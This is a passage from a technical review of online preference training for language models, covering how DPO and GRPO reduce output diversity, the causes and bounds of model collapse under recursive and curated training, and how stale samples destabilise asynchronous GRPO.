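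That calculation assumes unlimited sampling. In a batch of eight rollouts, a correct answer with a 1% probability fails to appear 92% of the time. Training then reinforces the correct answers that did appear, which makes the missing one less likely. If the answer is missed repeatedly, it can become so rare that the model effectively never produces it again.

Real models also can't represent every distribution, so the best training can do is find the best one the model can represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when $\beta$ is small, which one is best depends mainly on accuracy. At $\beta=0.001$, the value Lanchantin and colleagues used for GRPO, a narrow policy that is right 99% of the time scores higher on the training objective than a varied one that is right 98% of the time, even if the narrow policy is almost 10 nats further from the reference.

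Diversity falls most when the model is rewarded for agreement among its own answers. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) describes a method that treats the model's most common answer as correct. On a set of competition problems, the method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 10.4% to 10.8% but cut its success rate over multiple attempts from 35.5% to 14.9%.

### What happens over repeated rounds

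Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, were among the first to track diversity through a training loop. Their models answered each training problem 50 times. They compared three versions of the loop, which trained the next model to imitate the correct answers, trained it by DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect ones, or alternated between the two methods. On school maths problems, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 61.8% to a peak of 68.9% with imitation, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with alternation. Gains generally levelled off after four or five rounds.

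Over the same rounds, Mistral's correct and incorrect answers both became less varied in wording, meaning and equations, whichever method the researchers used. Wu and colleagues then gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each problem that it had missed but a later model had solved. It solved nearly all of them, so the loop had mostly taught the model to choose answers it could already produce.

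Answers to easy problems lose the most diversity. In a similar DPO loop, *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) grouped problems by how often the model solved them. Diversity among correct answers fell by 43.8% on the easiest group and 19.7% on the hardest.

Lanchantin and colleagues measured next-token entropy in the online experiments described earlier. In maths training, entropy fell substantially with both DPO and GRPO, although the average rollout length stayed stable. They measured no fall with offline DPO, but that measurement used old rollouts rather than the current model's answers, so it could have missed a fall.

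Entropy fell less in chat training, even though untied scores and the lower $\beta$ used for chat should both encourage narrowing. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that graded rewards and gradual improvement may explain the difference. The chat runs also had a tighter cap on gradient size, so the policy may have been further from its optimum. Chat answers could also have lost variety of ideas without much change in entropy, as in the geometry example.

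### When the questions repeat

In self-play, the model writes its own training questions, and these can also lose variety. R-Zero alternates between training two copies of a model. A "Challenger" writes maths questions, and a "Solver" answers each one several times and learns to give its own most common answer. The Challenger's reward is highest when about half of the Solver's answers agree, because the question is then neither too easy nor too hard. The reward is reduced for questions whose wording resembles that of others in the same batch.

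In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. The penalty failed to keep the questions varied because it did not cover earlier rounds and missed questions that differed only on the surface, such as one about chickens and rabbits and another about cars and wheels that need the same algebra. The share of new questions that repeated old ones, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 71% to 84%.

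Li and colleagues changed the penalty to compare each new question with all the earlier ones. To leave the story out of the comparison, they had another model translate each question into a short program that solves it. They also mixed some old questions into the Solver's training. Repetition fell from 59% to 53%, and the maths score rose every round, reaching 52.6. The score was 49.6 with neither the comparison with earlier rounds nor the old questions, and 50.5 when the comparison used wording instead of programs.

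Repetition seems to have been the main cause of R-Zero's decline. Wrong majority answers could also have done damage, since nobody checked them, but the improved version used the same labelling and kept getting better. R-Zero's score fell much less with an 8-billion-parameter model, from 54.7 to 53.1, so the severity of the decline may depend on model size.

### Is less variety a bad thing?

Developers want some of this narrowing, because removing wrong answers also makes a model's answers less varied. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers by measuring diversity first among all 16 answers to a prompt and then among the correct ones only. On two sets of school maths problems and one of geometry, 57–64% of the lost diversity was narrowing among correct answers, and the rest came from removing errors. For instructions with checkable formatting rules,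 narrowing among correct answers made up 83% of the loss. On one set of programming problems it made up less than 10%, although the correct programs were more alike by a measure of code structure.

Narrowing may also help a model write long answers. *Predicting vs. Acting* proposes that a model can plan a coherent essay only if its own later sentences are fairly predictable, and that the repeated passages serve as an outline. In the Olmo experiments, judges preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the final models' stories were much more alike.

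The strongest argument against narrowing is that it can limit later learning. GRPO and DPO both learn by comparing a model's answers, so a model that always uses the same method may never find a better one.

A model with less varied answers also gains less from extra computation when it answers. Majority voting, which samples many answers and returns the most common, raised the Olmo base model's score on school maths by 24 points but the final reasoning model's by only 0.4. However, the final model already scored 93% and had little room to improve. On questions about common misconceptions, voting made every model worse because the most common answer was the misconception. Where people legitimately disagree, a single polished answer can hide the disagreement.

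Imitation training can reduce diversity more than preference training does. In the reasoning version of Olmo, imitation of two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning. DPO then removed another 4%, and reinforcement learning restored about 4%. In the ordinary chat version, which learned from more varied sources, imitation removed 38% and DPO 23%. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average, but were far less accurate. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models have the opposite problem and are more varied than the human text they should resemble.

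### Rewarding entropy

The most direct remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the objective. The KL penalty already contains one, since

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi)+\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy over whole answers. An extra bonus of weight $\alpha$ changes the best policy to

$$\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r}{\alpha+\beta}\Big)$$

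With $\alpha=\beta$, the bonus reduces the probability ratio between two equally rewarded answers from 9:1 to 3:1. But it favors unlikely outputs whether they contain a new method or a typing error. Applied token by token, the same flattening would raise the odds of a typing error from one in a million to one in a thousand, so most 1,000-token answers would contain one unless the reward discouraged it.

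Lanchantin and colleagues tried bonuses with weights from 0.0001 to 0.0005 in their maths runs. They had difficulty keeping entropy stable throughout training and left the problem unsolved.

### Choosing varied pairs

*DIVE* changes which answers go into the preference pairs but keeps the same objective. For each problem, it pools the answers from every round so far and discards extreme outliers. It then builds a training set by repeatedly adding the answer that most increases variety. The table compares this method with random selection on Mistral 7B, using 50 samples per problem. The wording and meaning scores cover correct answers only.

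| Problems and method | Wording | Meaning | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, ordinary loop | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| School maths, *DIVE* | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| Competition maths, ordinary loop | 0.612 | 0.228 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| Competition maths, *DIVE* | 0.692 | 0.273 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

Diversity increased substantially, and single-attempt accuracy did not fall. However, the model didn't solve more problems in 50 attempts. This suggests that the method preserves alternative solutions but doesn't help the model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

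Pooling answers from earlier rounds kept more variety than drawing more new answers each round, and it took 60 samples per problem over six rounds instead of 210. Starting the pool early matters because a method that the model has stopped using is hard to recover through further sampling.

A method can also raise one measure of diversity while lowering another. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compared several methods on a small Qwen model. GRPO reduced the variety of equations, wording and meaning among correct answers on all six maths benchmarks. On one benchmark, a method meant to promote diversity raised the score for equation diversity from 0.42 to 0.99 but lowered the score for wording diversity from 0.48 to 0.33.

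### Changing the penalty

Raising $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference, but how much closer depends on the direction in which the KL divergence is measured. In *ARMOR* (2026), a higher $\beta$ sharply reduced the KL divergence in the direction used in the training objective. The KL divergence in the opposite direction, which is large when the policy has dropped answers that the reference gives, shrank much more slowly.

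How much a strong penalty helps depends on the reference model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six values of $\beta$ on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. On a planning task where the starting model's answers were already very varied, the highest value kept nearly all of that variety, and pass@8 was 82.5%. On a maths task, the same value limited pass@8 to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that replayed old solutions.

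Another idea is to penalise the divergence from the reference to the policy instead. Suppose two strategies start at 50:50, their rewards differ by 0.5 and $\beta=0.1$. At the optimum, the usual penalty leaves the worse strategy with 0.7% of the probability, and the reversed one leaves it with 9%. But *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the best strategy still takes over as $\beta$ shrinks. At $\beta=0.01$, the other strategy keeps only 1%. The reversed penalty doesn't help with tied rewards either, because it also leaves a 9:1 split unchanged.

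Making equally rewarded answers equally likely requires a different training target. GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, a target explicitly designed to have several peaks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, so a rare success gets a larger reward than a common one. At the optimum, outcomes appear in proportion to their original rewards, so two equally good outcomes are equally common. For text, someone must first decide what counts as one outcome. If every wording counted separately, the method would reward paraphrases as much as new ideas.

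A simpler approach is to change which problems the model trains on. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it can probably already solve it within 256. With a true success rate of one in eight, the chance of failing all 256 times is about one in $10^{15}$. Chen and colleagues therefore trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. There were no correct answers to reinforce, so training could only make the wrong ones less likely. Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above that of the starting model, whereas training on problems with higher success rates made it fall.

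## Model collapse: when it applies to preference training

A model that learns from its own outputs can lose variety even when nobody judges them. Two papers from 2023 made this problem widely known. In *The Curse of Recursion*, Shumailov and colleagues trained sequences of models, each on samples from the one before, and the rare and extreme cases in the original data disappeared over the generations. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad and colleagues found similar damage in image generators. The fear was that AI output would fill the web and end up in the training data of later models.

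Online preference training also trains a model on its own outputs, and it may cause the same decline if the assumptions of the original argument hold. Those assumptions are easiest to see in a very simple case.

### Fitting a bell curve to its own samples

Take a "model" that is only a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Draw $n$ samples from it, fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, draw $n$ samples from the new curve, and repeat. The fitted mean is the samples' average $\bar x$, and the fitted variance is their average squared distance from $\bar x$. Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean:

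$$\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-\mu)^2=\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2+(\bar x-\mu)^2$$

On average the left side equals $\sigma^2$ and the last term equals $\sigma^2/n$, so the expected fitted variance is $\sigma^2(n-1)/n$. After $k$ generations,

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2]=\Big(\frac{n-1}{n}\Big)^k\sigma^2\approx e^{-k/n}\,\sigma^2$$

With $n=100$, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations. The rest has turned into movement of the mean, whose variance across many repeated runs equals the variance the curves have lost. Each run has narrowed around a different point, but the runs taken together are as spread out as they were at the start.

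Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ would keep the expected variance constant, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that individual runs still collapse. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves only 99%, and these losses accumulate. With $n=100$, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations if the divisor is $n-1$, and about 13% if it is $n$. The average across runs is higher in both cases because a few runs have unusually large variances.

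### Why rare cases disappear first

Suppose the model is a list of word frequencies. Each model generates a corpus, and the next model gives every word the frequency it had in that corpus. A word's expected frequency never changes, but its actual count goes up and down at random. If the count reaches zero, the next model gives the word zero probability, and the word can never return. Rare words are more likely to be lost this way than common ones because their counts are closer to zero.

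The formulas that Suresh and colleagues derive give a word that appeared once in the original corpus about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations. The chance is 18% for a word that appeared ten times and about one in 30 million for one that appeared 100 times. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) reports that tracking exact counts reveals losses that a bell-curve approximation misses. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that low-resource languages and marginalised communities are often rare in the data, and so may suffer these losses earlier and more severely.

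### Do the errors add up fast enough to matter?

The argument for model collapse rests on four assumptions: each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, no fresh data enters, nothing selects among the outputs, and errors accumulate across generations.

Sampling errors add up, but slowly when samples are plentiful. For the bell curve, collapse takes on the order of $n$ generations, where $n$ is the number of samples per generation, and real training sets are large. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) identifies the new randomness in each round as the main cause and shows that a growing sample size can keep the error from diverging. If the bell curve started with 100 samples and the number doubled every generation, at least 98% of the expected variance would remain no matter how many generations followed, but the twentieth generation would need 52 million samples.

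Biased sampling speeds up collapse. Many systems favour a model's more probable outputs when they generate text or images. If this bias cut the variance by 10% per generation, less than a tenth would remain after 22 generations, however many samples were drawn each time. The language-model experiments described below fit this pattern, since errors grew faster when the researchers sampled more conservatively.

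Variance can also be a poor measure of collapse. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* that variance usually takes an extremely large number of generations to become negligible, while the quality and variety of images deteriorate much sooner. They trained diffusion models from scratch on small pictures of animals and vehicles, with each generation using only the previous one's images. The early models drew new pictures, but later ones copied their training images. The images had gathered into tight clusters, although their overall spread had hardly changed. Across training sets of different sizes, the entropy of the set closely tracked how much the model's images differed from its training images. The bell curve is therefore a good guide to the direction of the decline, but a poor one to its speed or form in a real model.

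### Replacing old data or keeping it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that new data replaces old. They pretrained sequences of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Errors on real stories rose from generation to generation when each new model trained only on stories by the previous one, but stayed level or fell when each trained on the original data plus the stories by all earlier models.

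They explained the difference with linear regression. Each generation fits a linear model with $d$ inputs to $T$ examples and then produces new labels with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the new labels replace the old ones, the expected error after $k$ generations, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,k$$

If the labels accumulate, it is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac1{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

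When generation $i$'s labels first enter the training set, they make up $1/i$ of it. Their noise therefore shifts the fitted model $1/i$ as much as it would if the model were trained on those labels alone, and adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error. After 100 generations, the squared error is 100 times its first-generation level if each generation's data replaces the last, but only 1.6 times if the data accumulates.

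The benefit of accumulating data might come only from having a larger dataset. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this by giving each generation a completely new synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one. In the regression, the error then grows roughly with the logarithm of the generation number $k$, reaching 5.2 times the first-generation level after 100 generations. Their language models also kept getting worse, but more slowly than with smaller replacement datasets. Dataset size therefore explains only part of the benefit of keeping old data.

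The result has other limits. The regression reuses the same real inputs in every generation and generates only the labels, so it can't show rare inputs being lost. The error is also only bounded, whereas the same amount of real data would have kept reducing it towards zero. In an image model trained on celebrity faces, the error still rose slowly with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared.

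Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that grows without limit as model collapse. *FORTIFAI* (Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, and that larger models and datasets don't reliably prevent it. The two positions are compatible if Dohmatob and colleagues' "collapse" includes falling short of what real data would have achieved.

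### Adding fresh data

The experiments in *FORTIFAI* allowed fresh data. They are also closer to fine-tuning, because the researchers started from pretrained Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models and carried the weights over from stage to stage. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data, and the researchers added the same amount of new human text each time, so by the last stage human text made up only about a sixth of the total. Collapse still occurred, though not reliably with fewer than six stages. Ignoring tokens that the model already predicted with high confidence delayed collapse and let the models tolerate more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data.

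Larger amounts of fresh data help more, but no single proportion is safe in every case. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the limit on synthetic data depends on the task. One theorem allows any proportion of synthetic data below 100%, provided that the best available model fits the real data closely enough and training starts near that model.

### When people choose among the outputs

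That theorem comes from *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024). The paper mainly examines the premise that nothing selects among the outputs, which is often false. The image service Midjourney, for example, shows four pictures per request, and users enlarge the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB collected the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from people's choices.

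In the theory, a user sees $K$ outputs from the current model and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. With $K=2$ this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next model learns to imitate the picks, which gives

$$\pi_{k+1}(x)=K\,\pi_k(x)\,q_k(x)$$

where $q_k(x)$ is the average probability that a user picks $x$ when the other $K-1$ outputs are random samples from $\pi_k$. This probability is always below 1, so no output can become more than $K$ times as common in one round. As $K$ grows, the update approaches $\pi_{k+1}\propto\pi_k\,e^{r}$. This is the formula for KL-penalised training with $\beta=1$ and a reference model reset every round, even though the model only imitated what people picked and never saw a reward or a rejected output.

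Ferbach and colleagues prove that, in every round,

$$\mathbb{E}_{k+1}[e^{r}]\ge\mathbb{E}_k[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_k[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward within the starting model's reach. The average therefore climbs until it reaches the maximum, and the variance of the reward vanishes. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they keep their original proportions.

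The proof assumes that preferences never change, that people follow the choice rule above, and that the next model matches the distribution of picks exactly. It also assumes that rewards have an upper limit and that the starting model gives some probability to outputs with rewards at or near that limit. Matching the distribution exactly is equivalent to having unlimited samples, so the narrowing comes entirely from selection and not from the random losses that cause the original form of collapse.

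Suppose a model draws three kinds of poster, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and users choose between two posters at a time.

| Round | A | B | C | Average reward | Variance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 47% | 37% | 16% | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 33% | 42% | 24% | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 21% | 44% | 35% | 1.15 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 5% | 34% | 61% | 1.56 | 0.34 |
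| 10 | 0.01% | 3.5% | 96.5% | 1.96 | 0.03 |

B gains at first because it usually beats A, but then it loses to C. The variance rises for two rounds before it falls, so someone checking early would have seen the posters becoming more varied.

Mixing in real data can preserve variety, though it may limit the gain in reward. Let $\lambda$ be the ratio of picked outputs to reference data, which may be real data or samples from the starting model. With $\lambda=1/2$ and the round-0 posters as the reference, the mix settles at about 53% A, 33% B and 14% C, and the average reward rises only from 0.50 to 0.61. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if $\lambda<1/(K-1)$, the KL divergence from the reference never exceeds $-\log(1-\lambda(K-1))$. That is, picks must make up less than $1/K$ of the data, or under a quarter with four pictures per request. In the poster example, the bound is 0.69 nats and the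 actual divergence is about 0.01.

They also retrained an image generator ten times on the standard CIFAR-10 picture set, keeping 2,500 of every 50,000 generated images. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator came to produce mostly aeroplanes. Rewarding the classifier's confidence in its top label, whatever the subject, still made the balance between subjects increasingly uneven, because that confidence was higher for some subjects than others. Mixing in real images kept the subjects roughly balanced while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

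People's tastes may also follow what they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that preferences drift towards the model's current output. Under this assumption, a model trained only on users' picks can lock in to whichever output has a large enough head start, even one that users wouldn't originally have chosen. Enough reference data leads to a single stable outcome from any starting point, but with moderately decisive users, the sensitivity bound in the proof covers only loops in which picks make up less than about 0.7% of the data.

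### When the choices are hostile or wrong

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that hires people to make bad choices on a rival's platform. Suppose genuine users prefer the better of two outputs 73% of the time. If the hired users always pick the worse one, they can reverse the overall preference by making up about 32% of all users. When genuine users prefer the better output more strongly, the share needed is closer to half.

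Hostile users can be less extreme than this, and may not even oppose genuine users. Wei and Zhang found that in all these cases the expected reward keeps rising if genuine and hostile users' values of $e^r$ are positively correlated across the model's current outputs. If the correlation is negative, the reward may oscillate or fall away from its maximum. Adding real data isn't a sufficient defence, because it pulls the model back towards the real distribution but doesn't correct the users' choices.

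The same mathematics covers an honest but mistaken judge. Suppose a judge with reward $\tilde r$ makes every choice, while true quality is $r$. With many outputs to choose from, one round changes the average by

$$\mathbb{E}_{k+1}[e^{r}]-\mathbb{E}_k[e^{r}]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_k(e^{r},e^{\tilde r})}{\mathbb{E}_k[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

The covariance is computed over the model's current outputs, so its sign can change as training changes the model. In the earlier example of a reward model that always favours longer answers, the covariance is positive while answers run from 100 to 200 words and negative once they all exceed 300. Training with this reward model therefore improves the model at first and then makes it worse, which is known as overoptimisation.

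### Code models that review their own code

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested different kinds of selection by fine-tuning four code models for five rounds, each time on 5,000 programs that the latest model had written. One version had no filter. Others kept only programs that compiled, or that passed fixed rules on length and repetition. In the self-review versions, the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept the quarter that it found most predictable or rated most clearly as "good" rather than "bad". The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short programming tasks.

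| Model | Before | No filter | Best fixed filter | Best self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama 7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every version ended far below its starting point. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs checks from outside the model, and they prove that a reviewer that gives the same score to everything the model writes is no better than no reviewer. They also report that self-ratings rose as correctness fell. But self-review did best on HumanEval+ for three of the four models, and on another benchmark, MBPP+, StarCoder2 did best with no filter. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between filters mean little.

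The fixed filters were poor tests of correctness, since a program can compile and still give the wrong answer. After ten rounds with the compile filter, 89% of sampled programs passed a test that ignored missing libraries, but only 11% ran without any error. Using fresh, verified code for 5% of the training data didn't help. By contrast, Mistral 7B improved by imitating its own answers in Wu and colleagues' maths loop, where the filter compared each answer with the known solution.

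Accumulating errors can't explain most of the damage to the code models. Without a filter, about four-fifths of SantaCoder's eventual drop came in the first round, before errors could build up over generations. By then its training loss was only 0.06, which suggests it had nearly memorised the 5,000 programs. Overfitting and forgetting are at least as plausible explanations as model collapse in the strict sense.

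### Which parts carry over

Online preference training does replace its data, since the standard loop discards each batch of outputs after a few updates, but it continues from earlier weights instead of fitting a new model from scratch. Suppose that in the bell-curve example each update moved the variance only 1% of the way to the newly fitted value. The expected shrinkage per update would drop from 1% to 0.01%, and the expected variance would take about 10,000 updates, instead of 100, to fall to 37% of its starting value. Continuing from earlier weights therefore slows the decline, but the Llama and code experiments show that heavy training on each batch can undo this advantage.

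The judge undermines the original argument more thoroughly because it adds information that the model didn't have. Real prompts also add information, as the fixed inputs do in the regression. But neither the judge nor the prompts can supply an output that the model never produces. The warning about rare cases therefore still applies, although the claim that decline is inevitable does not.

Selection also replaces sampling noise as the main cause of narrowing. With 10,000 samples per round, noise alone would take thousands of rounds to collapse the bell curve, but choosing between posters removed nearly all the variety in ten rounds, and more samples wouldn't have helped. In preference training, the entropy loss seen under reinforcement learning is therefore more likely to come from the reward than from model collapse. A sudden fall in reward is even less likely to come from sampling losses,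 because they build up slowly. It has other causes, such as stale data.

Ferbach and colleagues' theorem is a better fit for methods that imitate the winning outputs than for DPO, PPO or GRPO, which also make bad outputs less likely. None of the experiments above used any of those three methods. The theorem also doesn't cover training with a fixed reference, where the reference limits how far the rewards can compound.

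Mixing in reference data protects rare outputs better than a KL penalty does. In the poster example with $\lambda=1/2$, reference data makes up two-thirds of every training set, so no poster can fall below two-thirds of its original frequency. A KL penalty sets no such floor. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward gap of 2 divides the worse poster's odds by nearly 500 million. But reference data lowers reward, as the poster example showed, and it protects only the kinds of output it contains.

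The original argument applies most directly when a developer trains a new model on the unfiltered outputs of a preference-trained one. No judge selects among those outputs, and the new model can learn only from the variety the old model still produces.

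## How old the training samples can be

Most training systems let the copy of the model that generates samples fall behind the copy that learns from them, because waiting for fresh samples leaves processors idle. If the gap grows too large, training can collapse, meaning that reward falls abruptly and severely.

With a synchronisation interval of $S$ and a new batch for each update, the staleness of the next batch after $t$ updates is

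$$k_t=t-S\lfloor t/S\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Over a full cycle it averages $(S-1)/2$. The table shows the pattern for $S=4$, with version $n$ standing for the weights after $n$ updates.

| Update | Version that generates | Version that learns | Staleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

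Sample ages are less regular in systems that never pause generation. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the updates made while the model is still writing an answer from those made while the finished answer waits in a queue. Long answers become more stale because they take longer to write, and they tend to come from harder problems.

This can make stale samples look worse than they are. In the logs of *DORA* (2026), a training system that capped staleness at 3, answers with no staleness were right 58.9% of the time, and answers one update old were right 55.6% of the time. But the older answers were 47% longer at the median, and the accuracy gap vanished among problems of similar difficulty. Slight staleness therefore didn't lower the quality of the answers, although accuracy alone doesn't show how much a model learns from them.

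### Age, distance and repetition

An update count is an incomplete measure of how outdated a sample is, because some updates move the model further than others. If $\theta_t$ is the learner's weights, $\phi_t$ the generator's and $\eta$ a constant learning rate, the gap between them is

$$\theta_t-\phi_t=\eta\sum_{j=t-k_t}^{t-1}u_j$$

where $u_j$ is update $j$ before the learning rate scales it. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales gradients so that $u_j$ stays within a limited range. The largest possible gap is therefore roughly proportional to staleness times learning rate, and 30 updates at $\eta=10^{-7}$ can move the weights about as far as three at $10^{-6}$. The actual gap also depends on direction. A hundred equal steps in one direction cover 100 steps' distance, but a hundred in random directions typically cover about ten.

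Staleness doesn't measure how often a batch is reused either. Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on samples up to 32 updates old, using two queues that gave every update data of the same age. One queue supplied a new batch each time, and average reward ended at 0.70. The other accidentally reused its first batch for 33 updates, and reward later fell to almost zero in all four runs. The runs with both queues used the same training method, which included a correction for stale data.

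### Offline, semi-online and online DPO

Lanchantin and colleagues varied $S$ directly, training separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B for maths and for chat. In the table, GPT-4-1106 judged the AlpacaEval responses and GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard responses.

| Training | $S$ | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
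| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | unstable | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on Math500 and a little under half on AlpacaEval. In maths, refreshing the generator every 100 updates was enough to close the gap, even though the average sample was about 50 updates old. The samples had to come from a model that had already learned something from the training, but not necessarily the latest one.

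The maths comparison complicates this conclusion because the offline run kept its reference model fixed while the semi-online and online DPO runs updated theirs, so fresh samples may not account for the whole difference. The chat runs are a cleaner comparison because they all used a fixed reference, and the gap there was larger. GPT-4o also scored the chat model trained at $S=10$ about seven points below the fully online one on Arena-Hard, well outside the margins of error, but the difference was less than two points when GPT-4-1106 was the judge.

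At $S=100$, chat training was too unstable to use, although the learning rate was $10^{-6}$ in both tasks. One possible reason is repetition. With only 1,000 chat prompts and 32 used per update, the model would have gone through the whole set about three times between refreshes.

The optimiser settings may also have contributed. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant, $\epsilon$, which was $10^{-4}$ for maths and $10^{-8}$ for chat. If a weight has a steady gradient of $10^{-5}$, the maths setting moves it by about 9% of the learning rate per update, and the chat setting by almost 100%. The same staleness could therefore have let the weights move much further in chat. Lanchantin and colleagues found that a larger $\epsilon$ made sudden divergence in DPO less common. They also used a weaker KL penalty for chat, so the cause is uncertain.

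### Where GRPO collapses

Lanchantin and colleagues used GRPO only with fresh data. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it with stale data in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, using Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They used 7,500 maths problems with a right-or-wrong reward, and each update used eight answers to each of 256 problems. The loss had GRPO's usual clipping and a small KL penalty, but no further correction for staleness.

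They identified collapses from the average reward on training rollouts and used test accuracy as supporting evidence. The table shows how many updates each run lasted. The two model sizes gave identical results.

| $S$ | $\eta=10^{-6}$ | $\eta=5\times10^{-7}$ | $\eta=2\times10^{-7}$ | $\eta=10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

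Every run with the product $S\eta$ up to $1.6\times10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run at $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or above collapsed. Song and colleagues then narrowed this gap by training the 3-billion-parameter model at $S=32$ with four lower learning rates. All four runs were still stable after about 1,400 updates, including one with $S\eta=2.56\times10^{-6}$.

Among the runs that collapsed, $S$ made no difference to the timing. In every case,

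$$t_{\text{collapse}}=\frac{3.2\times10^{-5}}{\eta}$$

For example, with $S=16$ and $\eta=10^{-7}$, the product is $1.6\times10^{-6}$ and training is stable. Doubling the learning rate to $2\times10^{-7}$ raises the product to $3.2\times10^{-6}$, and the formula predicts a collapse after 160 updates, at the tenth refresh. Unstable runs can improve on both training and test problems before they lose their gains, so a developer who compared the two settings after 100 updates might choose the unstable one.

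In the same example, the run with $S=16$ and $\eta=5\times10^{-7}$ collapses at update 64. Cutting the learning rate to $2\times10^{-7}$ only delays the collapse to update 160. Halving $S$ to 8 as well makes the run stable.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on different maths problems at $S=16$, also collapsed at the three higher learning rates and was stable at $10^{-7}$. It collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates, twice as many as Llama.

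### How firm the two laws are

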